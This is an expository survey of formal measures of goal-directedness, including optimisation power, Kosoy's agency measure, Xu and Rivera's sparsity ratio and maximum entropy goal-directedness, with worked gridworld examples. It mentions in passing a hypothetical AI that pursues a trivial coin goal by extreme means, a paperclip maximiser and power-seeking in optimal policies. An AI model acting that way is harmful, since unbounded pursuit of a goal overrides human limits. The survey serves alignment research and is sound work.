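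Calling this triangle a device is reasonable, since it pursued none of the goals, but the margin depended on the details of the two mixtures, and a small change could reverse it. For example, the observer could add a fifth goal, a constant reward that makes every move equally good. An agent with this goal chooses evenly among the four moves, so the goal predicts the path exactly as well as chance, and the agent loss falls to about 138.6 + ln 5 = 140.2. The observer would then assign a probability of about 80% to an agent having produced the same random path.

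One remedy is to include random choice as a third explanation. With equal priors on all three, random choice gets a posterior probability of about 95%, "device" 5% and "agent" less than 1%. Another is to report how much each explanation improves on chance, as MacDermott and colleagues do, as well as which explanation does better.

### How the verdict depends on the candidates

Orseau and colleagues remark that a simple reactive rule explains the wall-following triangle's behaviour better than a desire to avoid walls does. Their figures don't test this directly, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals the observer chose by hand. The agent loss of 45.55 shows only that the triangle was not seeking a balloon.

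Adding a goal can completely change a result. Suppose the observer adds "keep going round this circle" as a fifth goal, with a reward for each step in the right direction. Each of the circling triangle's 25 moves is then the single best move for that goal, so the agent loss is about ln 26 + ln 5, or 4.9 nats. The device loss is 18.01, so the comparison now favours "agent" by about 500,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues avoided made-up goals like this one by using only four goals, all of them places in the maze.

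The agent mixture also assumes a model of the world. In the experiment, the observer worked out the best moves from the true map, and so assumed that the triangle knew the map too. Suppose the charger in the ten-move example has moved, and the robot walks ten steps towards the charger's old position, directly away from the new one. Every move counts as a mistake, and the loss is 13.4 nats, barely better than chance. If the observer had known what the robot believed, the loss would have been 2.4 nats. The general theory allows for agents that are unsure about their environment and learn about it as they go, but the observer still has to decide what they believe at the start.

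The ε-greedy model also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over all the inferior moves, but real players make small mistakes much more often than large ones. Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves and picks the best half the time and the second best the other half. With ε = 0.5, the model gives the second-best move a probability of 0.5/29, the same as a move that throws away the queen. Its average loss is 2.38 nats per move, while a model that matched the player's actual move frequencies would have a loss of 0.69. Predicting every legal move with equal probability would give 3.40, so the goal of winning still helps predict the player's moves, but the method greatly understates how much.

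The result depends just as much on the devices. If the observer removes the last move from the contexts, a device can react only to the cell ahead. For a triangle circling in open space, that cell is always empty, so the device can no longer learn which way to turn. Its loss rises from about 18 to 37.8, slightly above the agent's 37.48. "Agent" is then the more likely explanation, at 59%, even though the original device mixture predicted the same path well.

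Making the devices more capable has the opposite effect. A device that could sense the direction of the magenta balloon could follow the rule "move towards it", which would be hard to distinguish from having the balloon as a goal. The thermostat is ambiguous in the same way. And if the devices include every computer program, some will contain a complete agent, so Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run.

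Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare the goal explanation with a simpler alternative, that the policy was picked at random. They calculate the probability of getting the observed policy by choosing a random reward function and solving for its best policy. They then divide this by the probability of getting the same policy by choosing one at random. A ratio of 1 means the policy provides no evidence either way. In practice, they estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell policies from the two sources apart.

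This baseline is easy to define, but it gives no special weight to simple habits. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has about a million deterministic policies, all equally likely under the baseline, so "always go up" is no more likely than a policy with no pattern. This makes the baseline less useful than a set of devices for ruling out a jammed steering mechanism. Xu and Rivera are also concerned that random policies may be too easy to distinguish from highly coherent ones. The classifier's output would then stay close to 0 or 1 and give little information about differences between coherent policies. They propose a series of baselines, each a little more goal-directed than the last.

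### Asking for consistency instead of prediction

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether one can consistently interpret a system as an agent that has beliefs and acts optimally on them. They don't compare this interpretation with a competing explanation. A *POMDP*, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the agent can't see the state directly and has to infer it from sensor readings.

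This method requires the observer to know the system's internal states and how inputs change them. The observer proposes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) and translates each internal state into a belief, which gives a probability for each hidden state of the POMDP. The interpretation must meet two conditions. When the system receives an input, its new internal state must translate into the belief that Bayes' rule would give, and the system's output must always be the best action for its current belief.

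Biehl and Virgo give the example of a machine whose internal state is a number *m* between 0 and 1. The machine outputs 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. Its inputs are also 1 or 2, and after each one it updates *m* by a fixed formula. They interpret *m* as the probability that a hidden variable is in state 1 rather than state 2.

Suppose *m* = 0, which represents certainty that the hidden variable is in state 2, and the machine outputs 1. In the proposed POMDP, the hidden variable then moves to either state with probability 1/2. The next input is 1 with probability 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. If the input is 1, Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The machine's formula also sets *m* to 15/20 − 1/2 = 0.25. Bayes' rule and the formula agree for every other value of *m* and every other input too, and the machine's outputs match the best policy for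 this problem, which Sondik worked out in 1978.

The beliefs have to be consistent, but they needn't be true. The machine could be connected to a world that has nothing like the hidden variable, and the interpretation would still hold. This handles false beliefs better than the gridworld experiment did, since a robot that looks for its charger in the old place can be rational given what it believes. But a system fails the test if it only approximates Bayes' rule or occasionally chooses a worse action. The test also gives only a yes or no, and it requires access to the system's internals.

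*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) applies a similar idea to behaviour alone. It assumes an observer who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer imagines an environment that includes a success signal the system can't see. If the system's policy maximises the probability of at least one success in that environment, the observer may treat the system as believing it is there and trying to succeed.

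Every system passes this test. For example, every policy is optimal in an environment where success doesn't depend on what the system does. A stricter test requires an environment in which the system's policy is the only optimal one. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that such an environment exists exactly when the policy is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, the observer can imagine a world in which a single departure from it makes success permanently impossible. On this interpretation, the circling triangle believes that it can never succeed if it stops circling. A random policy can't be the only optimal one because, if it is optimal, so are the deterministic policies it mixes.

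McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and aim it at attempts to detect agents by their behaviour, such as that of Orseau and colleagues. As with made-up rewards, optimality alone isn't enough to identify an agent. The theorem is compatible with the gridworld results because that experiment allowed only four goals and one map, but it means the results depend on those restrictions. This fits Rajcic and Søgaard's view of such scores.

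Consistency also puts only weak limits on what a system believes. Suppose an agent needs only one success. Its first move leads to success and world X with probability 0.9, and to failure and world Y with probability 0.1, but the agent can't tell which happened. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring a first. The agent should choose B, because its choice matters only in Y. An observer who inferred its beliefs from this action alone could conclude that it was sure of being in Y, when it should think X nine times more likely.

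McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't rank the interpretations it permits. It treats "this robot wants to reach its charger" and "this robot believes it must make exactly these moves" as equally acceptable. An observer can rank interpretations by comparing their predictions, but only after choosing which goals and devices to consider and how to weight them.

They suspect that the answer may lie in *bounded rationality*, which means doing as well as possible with limited memory or computing power. Such limits can change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose a driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit, but can't tell the exits apart or remember passing one. Always turning off fails, and so does never turning off. Turning off with probability 1/2 at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time. This policy looks like coin-tossing, but it is the only optimal one for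 a driver with those limits.

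## Measures based on simple goals and rare success

Any behaviour fits some goal, but a goal invented to fit a complicated behaviour takes about as long to write down as the behaviour itself. Several researchers have therefore built measures that count behaviour as evidence of a goal if the goal is short to state and few alternative behaviours would serve it equally well. The researchers express both the length of the goal and the rarity of such behaviour in bits, where an event with probability 1/2ⁿ carries *n* bits.

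### Optimisation power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring a process by how small a target it hits. The observer needs a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, and a way of measuring how much of the space of outcomes any set of them takes up. Sometimes counting them is enough. Optimisation power is then

OP = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred)

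Suppose a robot in a grid of 100 cells prefers cells closer to its charger. If it ends in the charger's cell, only one outcome in 100 is at least as good, so its optimisation power is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If it stops one cell short, the charger's cell and its four neighbours are all at least as good, so its optimisation power is 4.3 bits.

This calculation takes the ranking as given. When an observer has to infer the ranking, Yudkowsky requires that stating what the system wants and how powerful it is shorten the total description of what the system does. Naming one of 100 cells as the robot's goal takes 6.6 bits and saves the 6.6 bits otherwise needed to say where the robot stopped, so a single trip gives no net saving. That seems right, because the observer could have named whichever cell the robot stopped in. If the robot then reaches the same cell from a different starting point, the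 goal saves another 6.6 bits without having to be stated again.

Yudkowsky adds that there must be no better description that avoids goals. If a coin always lands heads, saying so is enough, without adding that the coin wants to. He expects explanations based on goals to do better than mechanical ones when an observer who disturbs a system can't predict its next steps but can still predict where it will end up.

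Readers of the post raised several problems. One pointed out that an outcome can be improbable by chance and still be evidence against an optimiser. If any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that none is present, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The observer therefore also needs to know how probable the outcome would be if an optimiser were present.

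Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin does not land heads on its next flip. The AI can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a system pursues its goal in a limited way.

A third example was writing 10 million binary digits with no two neighbours the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce one. Yudkowsky replied that the task looks easy because people see the short program immediately, and that it would be extremely hard for a process trying strings at random. This is a fair defence of optimisation power as a measure of outcomes, but judging whether a system has a goal also requires knowing how simple a program could have produced the same result.

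John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) draws a different link between goals and description length. For any utility function *u* over a finite set of outcomes, there is a code that gives outcome *x* a length of log₂ *Z* − *a* *u*(*x*) bits, where *a* is any positive number and *Z* makes the corresponding probabilities add up to 1. Better outcomes have shorter codes, so raising expected utility is the same as shortening the average code. Suppose the charger is worth 1, the other 99 cells are worth 0, and *a* is log₂ 100. The charger's code is then 1.0 bits long and every other cell's is 7.6 bits. A robot that reaches the charger 90% of the time averages 1.7 bits, compared with 7.6 for one that stops at random. The average code length gives a score once the observer has chosen a goal, but it doesn't help choose the goal, because the same construction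 works for every utility function.

### From outcomes to policies

Optimisation power can't distinguish a robot that sought its charger from one that drifted there by luck. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a technical post on the AI Alignment Forum, applies a similar formula to policies. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random from some baseline does at least as well as the system's policy.

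Suppose a robot's policy is a table with one of four moves for each cell of an open 10-by-10 grid. There are 4¹⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰, such tables. In the charger's own cell, any of the four moves will do. In the other 18 cells of the charger's row and column, only one move brings the robot closer to the charger, and in the remaining 81 cells, two moves do. So 2⁸¹ × 4 = 2⁸³ tables always take a shortest route, which is one in 2¹¹⁷. A robot with one of these tables gets 117 bits for the rarity of its success. Subtracting the roughly 7 bits needed to name the charger's cell leaves about 110.

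Suppose the observer instead proposes that the robot's goal is to make exactly the moves in its table. Only one table in 2²⁰⁰ achieves this, so success is 83 bits rarer than it is for the charger goal. But stating the goal takes 200 bits, and subtracting those from the 200 bits of rarity leaves zero.

| Proposed goal | Rarity of success (bits) | Length of goal (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
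| Reach the charger | 117 | 7 | 110 |
| Make exactly these moves | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| None (all outcomes equally good) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* derives this difference in another way. It defines a system's *telos* as the length of the shortest direct description of its behaviour minus the length of the shortest description that uses a goal. The second description must also pick out the system's behaviour from all those that are optimal for the goal. In the grid, that takes 83 bits, so the telos is 200 − (7 + 83) = 110 bits. Without this requirement, the goal of valuing everything equally would always give the shortest description, since it is extremely short to state and every behaviour is optimal for it.

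According to the essay, an AI built to maximise paperclips would have an enormous telos, because it would respond to obstacles in complicated ways while its goal stayed simple. A pocket calculator would have almost none, because its only plausible goal, giving the right answer to whatever the user types, is as complicated to describe as its behaviour. The essay places humans somewhere in between.

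*Goals and short descriptions* suggests comparing a goal's complexity with the size of the environment. A rule that recognises the exit of a small maze also works in a large one. In an open grid of 100 by 100 cells, the rarity of always taking a shortest route to the charger rises to about 10,200 bits, while naming the charger's cell still takes only about 13 bits.

Bayes' theorem turns these differences into probabilities. The observer gives each candidate goal *U* a prior probability proportional to 2^−K(*U*), where K(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it, and multiplies this by the probability of the system's policy if *U* were its goal. *PreDCA*, a post on an alignment proposal that uses this idea, gives the formula

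Pr(*U*) ∝ 2^−K(*U*) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well by *U*)

Bayes' theorem gives this result if all policies are equally common in the baseline and a system with goal *U* is equally likely to have any policy that does at least as well as the observed one. In the grid example, the goal of reaching the charger is then 2¹¹⁰ times as probable as the goal of making exactly those moves.

However, the answer depends heavily on how the observer draws the random policies. A robot whose jammed steering always sends it up also follows only one of the 2²⁰⁰ possible tables. If "go up in every cell" takes 10 bits to state, this robot scores 190 bits, far more than the one that finds its charger. A commenter on *PreDCA* raised the same problem for humans. If a person's actions outnumber the bits needed to specify their brain, the formula will assign them the goal of doing exactly what that brain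 would do.

Commenters endorsed fixing this by sampling policies in a way that favours short programs. The policy of always going up is then sampled often, so matching it is no longer a rare success.

### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, builds this preference for short programs into the definition. Her Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, gives a policy π the score

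*g*(π) = sup_{*U*, *M*} [ min_{π′} K(π′) − K(*U*, *M*) ]

The minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π. *U* is a candidate utility function. *M* is a universal programming language (one that can express any computation). It represents the agent's initial beliefs, because the agent gives more weight to environments with short programs in *M*. K is again the length of the shortest program, now in a reference language that the observer fixes in advance. "Sup" means that the observer uses the goal and beliefs that give the highest value.

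A policy therefore scores highly if there is a short combination of goal and beliefs for which only long programs do as well as the policy. If the goal rewards doing exactly what π does, only π does as well, so the first term is K(π). But a program for this goal has to include a program for π, so the second term is also about K(π), and the difference is zero or less. Similarly, the jammed robot scores about zero because its policy and its supposed goal are both about 10 bits long.

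A computable policy can't score much more than the length in bits of its shortest program. Kosoy interprets the score as roughly the number of those bits that contribute to the policy's agency. A thermostat has a very short program, so its score must be low. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly and considers every computable environment, has an infinite score because no computable policy does as well.

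Long programs don't guarantee a high score either. A policy made by coin flips usually takes a very long program to describe, but Kosoy conjectures that it would have little agency on average.

Kosoy also hopes to use the measure to infer what an agent wants, and explicitly disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's pessimism about this. The natural candidates are the utility functions that give a policy its highest score. She doesn't expect a stable answer for something like a rock, but thinks there may be one for a highly agentic policy. Her first precise conjecture of this kind was false, because a policy can remain optimal when one changes the utility of everything that would follow an action the agent never takes. Even if the inference worked, it would rely on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the assumption that agents maximise their utility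 functions is built into the definition.

### The fixed cost of a planner

The robot that finds its charger scores much lower on Kosoy's measure than one would expect from the 110 bits above. A short program can move the robot to the charger's column and then along it, so the shortest program that does as well is only slightly longer than a description of the charger's location.

The same problem affects far more capable agents, because a planner, a goal and beliefs together form a complete program for the policy. If the planner takes 1,000 bits to describe and the goal and beliefs take 300, the policy takes at most about 1,300, and the goal can contribute a score of at most about 1,000. A more complicated goal lengthens the descriptions of the goal and the policy equally, so it doesn't raise this limit.

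Orseau and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for their comparison of agents with devices. If the devices include all computer programs, weighted by length alone, one of them is an interpreter that can run any agent. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of this interpreter to the description. With an interpreter of 20 bits, the evidence could never favour "agent" by more than about a million to 1, however long the observer watched. A realistic interpreter would be longer and the limit higher, but the limit would still depend on the interpreter's length, not on the system.

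AIXI avoids this limit only because no program can compute its policy. A commenter on Kosoy's post showed that the limit still applies to programs that approximate AIXI. Such a program needs a number that sets how closely it approximates AIXI, and a very fast-growing function can specify an enormous number in a few symbols. The program can therefore be short, and so score low relative to its goal, even though it pursues that goal almost perfectly. Kosoy agreed that the point was important and called the version based on length alone a toy model. She expects a realistic version to count computing time as well.

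Orseau and colleagues suggest a similar solution, the *speed prior*, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. In a simple version, each doubling of the running time lowers a program's weight as much as one extra bit of length. A short Go program that has to search through 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities would then be weighted as if it were about 100 bits longer. A device that embeds a planner no longer gets a high weight, so the goal can have a larger advantage.

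But this creates a new bias in favour of the agent explanation. To predict an agent's behaviour, the observer works out the best actions by solving the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of each action from the values of the situations it leads to. This computation doesn't count towards the length of the agent description, while everything a device computes counts towards the length of its description. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving a goal of length ℓ a prior weight of 2^−2ℓ, not 2^−ℓ. The penalty would rise from 7 to 14 bits for a 7-bit goal and from 200 to 400 bits for a 200-bit goal, so the correction mainly affects complicated goals. They offer this only as an example, and another correction could change which explanation is favoured.

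Counting the work of planning towards the complexity of both the device and the agent would not solve the problem. A device with a built-in planner would again be more complex than the agent by only the length of the planner, so the original limit would still apply. The goal description can have a large advantage only if the observer doesn't count the work of planning as part of that description's complexity.

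Checking who has won a game of Go is quick, but finding winning moves can take a great deal of computation or learned knowledge. A system that reliably finds them is using computation or knowledge that the statement of its goal does not contain, and a measure of goal-directedness should arguably detect this.

### Computing the score

No program can calculate K for every input. An observer can find a short program for a policy but can't in general prove that no shorter one exists. Estimates of Kosoy's score that use the best programs found so far can therefore be too high or too low. Missing a shorter policy that does as well raises the estimate, while missing a shorter description of the goal, or a better goal, lowers it.

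*PreDCA* suggests that an AI could make increasingly well-informed guesses about such quantities. Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to calculate optimisation power exactly for most real problems, and presents it as an ideal against which to judge practical methods.

Kosoy's score also depends on the reference language. Changing the language can shift the score only by a limited amount, whatever the policy, because a program that translates one language into another has a fixed length. This shift hardly matters for very high scores. But if the translator is 500 bits long, a score of 110 bits means little, and two systems with similar scores could switch ranks under another language.

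Some measures depend much more on the language. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure of intelligence is essentially the average reward a policy would earn across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Hibbard (2008) showed that this measure is biased unless one restricts which universal machine defines "simple". Kosoy's measure reduces the problem by letting the observer search over the agent's beliefs and penalizing the complexity of those chosen.

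### Sampling reward functions

Xu and Rivera designed their ratio of probabilities to be easier to compute than definitions like these. A policy counts as coming from a random reward if it is optimal or nearly optimal for one, and the score is

*G*(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

For instance, suppose a robot in one of two cells can either stay or move to the other. There are four deterministic policies, so a random choice gives each a probability of 1/4. If each cell has a random reward, the best policy is to go to the better cell and stay there. Each cell is equally likely to be the better one, so "go to the left cell and stay" has a probability of 1/2 under random rewards, and its score is 2. Shuttling between the cells is never the best policy, so it scores zero. It would score above zero if the rewards were for particular moves instead of cells.

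In larger environments, Xu and Rivera use a classifier. If both sources are equally common and the classifier gives "random reward" a probability of *p*, the score is *p*/(1 − *p*). In the two-cell example, a perfect classifier would give *p* = 2/3 for going to the left cell and staying there.

These measures use sparsity in place of description length. A *sparse* reward function rewards only a few states or moves, which makes it short to specify. Sampling sparse reward functions therefore favours policies with simple goals, which often require planning many steps ahead. But a policy can score highly because it is optimal for many different reward functions, even if none of them is a particularly convincing account of what the system is trying to do.

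In their main test, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 deterministic MDPs with 10 states and 4 actions. Every state had at least one action that led back to it (a *self-loop*). For half of the MDPs, they placed rewards on a random number of moves and found optimal policies. They assigned random policies to the other half.

Self-loops were the best single predictor of which kind of policy the classifier was given, followed by the number of states the policy could reach and then the distance to the loop in which it ended up. Combining the features improved accuracy by only about 1 to 4 percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method.

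The policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed took fewer self-loops. This makes sense, because a random policy chooses a self-loop in at least a quarter of states on average, whereas an optimal policy does so only when staying in the same state is worthwhile. Xu and Rivera connect the result with earlier work suggesting that optimal policies tend to keep their options open, a tendency Xu and Rivera treat as a sign of power-seeking.

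The test shows that a simple classifier can distinguish optimal policies from random ones, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier detects goals. For example, the triangle that ran in circles in Orseau and colleagues' gridworld never stayed in place, so a classifier relying on self-loops would tend to rate it as goal-directed.

Xu and Rivera also tried to extend the idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies of it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For some copies, the training loss covered every token (a word or piece of a word). For others, it covered only one random token in each sequence, which they treated as equivalent to a sparse reward. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of model using their internal activations, so the measure was not purely behavioural.

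When tested on models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems, the classifier rated the models trained on one token as the most sparse and those trained on every token as the least. Models trained on ten tokens came in between, although the classifier's training had included none of these. This suggests that it had learned something general about how the training loss affects activations. But a loss on one token is very different from a goal that requires long-term planning, so the experiment doesn't establish that the models differed in goal-directedness.

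In December 2024, MacDermott and colleagues published their measure of predictive gain over chance, which needs neither program lengths nor a sample of optimal policies. This makes the score much easier to compute, but the score no longer penalises complicated goals, so the observer has to limit the set of candidate goals to exclude any made to fit the behaviour.

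## Predictive gain over chance: maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures, in nats, how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices, once the observer has allowed for how well the system pursues that goal. A system that chooses at random scores zero, while one that always takes the single best action gets the maximum score for its number of options.

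### From a goal to a prediction

The observer starts with a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly influences, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct influences. In MacDermott and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The diagram's three variables are the side the cheese is on, the direction the mouse moves, and whether it gets the cheese. The observer picks the mouse's direction as the decision and getting the cheese as the target variable, then proposes a utility function over the target, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

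This utility function doesn't yet predict what an imperfect mouse will do. So for each achievable expected utility, the observer finds the policy with the highest entropy. Suppose the mouse's expected utility is 0.6, which means it gets the cheese 80% of the time. It might always find cheese on the left and find it 60% of the time on the right, or it might find it 80% of the time on both sides. The observer uses the second policy because it is more random (its entropy is 0.50 nats, against 0.34). The first policy assumes a difference between the sides that wanting cheese doesn't explain.

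Repeating this for every attainable utility gives a set of policies that runs from always missing the cheese to always getting it. The observer takes whichever of them best predicts the mouse's choices and subtracts the accuracy of random guessing:

MEG_*U*(π) = max_{π′ ∈ Π_*U*} E_π[ Σ_*D* ( ln π′(*D* | *o*_*D*) − ln(1/*n*_*D*) ) ]

π is the system's policy, and Π_*U* is the set of maximum-entropy policies for the utility function *U*. The sum runs over the system's decisions *D*. For each decision, *o*_*D* is what the system has observed beforehand, and *n*_*D* is the number of options available. E_π is an average over the situations and choices that π leads to.

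For a single decision, every policy in the set is a softmax policy with some rationality parameter β. A mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 is best predicted by the β that solves e^β/(e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, which is β = ln 2. The average log-loss is then 0.50 nats. Guessing between two directions has a loss of 0.69, so the score is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. (MacDermott and colleagues label this policy "0.8" where their notation calls for its expected utility, but 0.8 is the probability of getting the cheese.)

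| Probability of going to the cheese | Best β | Log-loss | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1 | ∞ | 0 | 0.69 |

The score rises steeply as behaviour becomes nearly perfect. A mouse that makes a mistake one time in ten gets only about half the score of a perfect mouse.

### Finding the best β over many steps

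In an MDP, a good choice now depends on what the system will do later, so the observer works backwards from the last step using Ziebart's *soft value iteration*. At the last step, the value of an action is simply its expected utility. At any earlier step *t*, it is

*Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) = E[ *U*ₜ + (1/β) ln Σ_*a′* exp(β *Q*ₜ₊₁(*s′*, *a′*)) ]

where *s′* is the next state. When β is large, the logarithmic term is close to the value of the best next action. When β is smaller, it also reflects how many reasonable actions will be available. The predicted probability of each action is then proportional to exp(β *Q*ₜ), as in the softmax rule.

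To find the best β, the observer compares expected utilities. The rate at which predictive accuracy changes with β is

E_π[*U*] − E_{π_β}[*U*]

which is the system's expected utility minus that of the softmax policy π_β. If the system does better than the softmax policy, the observer raises β, and if it does worse, the observer lowers it. Predictive accuracy is a concave function of β, so it has no false peaks where this procedure could get stuck.

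For the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, the observer might start at β = 0, where the softmax policy has an expected utility of 0. The mouse's expected utility is 0.6, so with a step size of 1, β rises by the gap of 0.6. The softmax policy now has an expected utility of 0.54, and β rises by the remaining gap of 0.06 to 0.66. Further steps bring β to ln 2, where both expected utilities are 0.6. For a perfect mouse, β would keep rising forever, but the score would converge to 0.69.

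Under this procedure, any two policies in an MDP with the same expected utility get the same score for that utility function, though MacDermott and colleagues don't say so. This is because the gain over chance is zero for every system at β = 0, and as β moves away from zero, the gain changes at a rate that depends on the system only through its expected utility. The mouse that finds the cheese every time it is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right scores 0.19, even though an observer who knew its habits could beat chance by 0.36.

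When the utility function is known, MEG is therefore a measure of the system's performance on a nonlinear scale. It can't distinguish a weak system using all of its ability from a strong one using little of it if they perform equally well. But unlike a search over all reward functions, it doesn't give a system a high score just for being predictable. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would, so its score for the goal of getting cheese is zero.

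### Scale, size and sign

Doubling every utility only halves the best β, so it leaves the score unchanged, as does adding a constant to all of them.

The score is never negative, because random choice is always in the set of candidate policies. Its upper limit is the sum of ln *n*_*D* over the decisions, which a system reaches if its policy is the only optimal one. Problems with more decisions, or more options per decision, therefore allow higher scores. A mouse that makes 100 separate choices and gets 80% of them right scores 19 nats, while a perfect mouse that makes one choice scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues read the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and on that reading the difference makes sense. To compare how consistently two systems pursue their goals, an observer would have to divide each score by the number of decisions or by its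 upper limit.

A system that can't affect its supposed goal always scores zero. If nothing the mouse does changes tomorrow's weather, every policy has the same expected utility for sunshine. The most random of these policies is uniform choice, which predicts the mouse's actions no better than chance.

A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with β = −ln 2. Reversing the sign of a utility function only reverses the sign of β, so seeking cheese and avoiding it have the same set of candidate policies. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they measure how unlikely it is that the system's performance was an accident, and a mouse seldom misses the cheese every time by accident. Everitt and colleagues' measure is instead negative for a system that does worse than chance.

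### When the goal is unknown

If the observer has several candidate goals, MEG is the highest score that any of them achieves. The observer can instead specify just the target variables and allow every utility function over them. This makes little difference for the mouse because, ignoring scale, there are only three utility functions over getting the cheese: preferring it, preferring to go without it, and not caring.

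For systems that follow instructions, the target variables need to include the instructions. Suppose a user tells a robot to go left or right, equally often, and the robot always obeys. If the only target is where the robot ends up, no fixed preference predicts its choices better than chance, so it scores zero. Adding the instruction to the targets lets the observer propose that the robot values being where the user sent it, which raises the score to ln 2, the maximum for two options.

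With many possible goals, the observer can't try each one in turn. MacDermott and colleagues instead represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its weights and β together, again by comparing what the system achieves with what the softmax policy achieves. This search can end at a goal that scores higher than similar goals but not the highest overall, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

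### Distant goals and nearer ones

An evaluator may worry that a system is pursuing something far in the future, which nobody can wait to observe. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about *pseudo-terminal goals* that can help. Let *T* be the distant target variables and *S* some nearer ones. If *S* screens off *T* from the system's decisions, meaning that once *S* is known, the decisions carry no further information about *T*, then

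MEG_*T*(*D*) ≤ MEG_*S*(*D*)

so the system appears at least as goal-directed towards the nearer variables as towards the distant ones.

Suppose a robot decides each evening whether to charge, and wants to finish a job the next day. It finishes 90% of the time with a full battery and 20% of the time with a flat one. An observer can replace the goal of finishing the job with one that values a full battery at 0.9 and a flat one at 0.2. Every policy has the same expected utility under both goals, so any prediction the observer could derive from the job goal also follows from the battery goal.

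The condition fails if the robot can affect the job in another way, such as by carrying its tools to the site. It can also fail because of what the robot knows. Suppose there is a job on only half of the days, and the robot can finish it if and only if its battery is full. The robot reads the calendar and charges only before working days. Its score for finishing jobs is 0.35 nats, because an observer who knows the goal can predict its choice perfectly before a working day but no better than chance before a day off. Its score for the battery level is zero, because it charges exactly half the time. If the observer adds the calendar to the nearer variables, the condition holds again, and the score for the battery and calendar together is 0.69 nats.

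MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. This is true if "tomorrow" covers every route by which today's choices affect next week, and anything relevant to next week that the agent has observed. In an MDP, recording the complete state is enough, but recording only part of it isn't guaranteed to be. The theorem doesn't work in reverse, since an evaluator can't tell from a high score for keeping the battery full whether the robot wants a full battery for its own sake, for tomorrow's job or for something else.

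### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between the two. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one cell further up than its move would take it. The reward is 10 in the goal cell, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. To score the agent without assuming this reward, they searched over utility functions of the agent's position, represented by a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

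In one experiment, they used ε-greedy policies and varied the error rate ε from 0.1 to 0.9.

| ε | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. The score of 2.4 at ε = 0.1 is surprisingly low, because an agent that made no mistakes scored 37.8 for the same reward in the other experiment. A 10% error rate therefore seems to have removed about 94% of the score.

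The likely reason is that under the softmax rule, mistakes are rarer when more utility is at stake, whereas an ε-greedy agent makes them equally often whatever the stakes. Suppose an agent faces two choices, one with 1 unit of utility at stake and the other with 10, and gets each right 90% of the time. An observer who knew this would beat chance by 0.74 nats. But a softmax agent that loses as much utility has a low β, about 0.26, and would get the low-stakes choice right only 57% of the time. The softmax model therefore underestimates the agent's accuracy on the low-stakes choice and overestimates it on the high-stakes one, and the score is only 0.46 nats. The effect would be much larger in CliffWorld, which has many low-stakes moves and a few that lead over the cliff. Orseau and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness, since it assumes ε-greedy mistakes and so understates the goal-directedness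 of agents that mostly make small ones.
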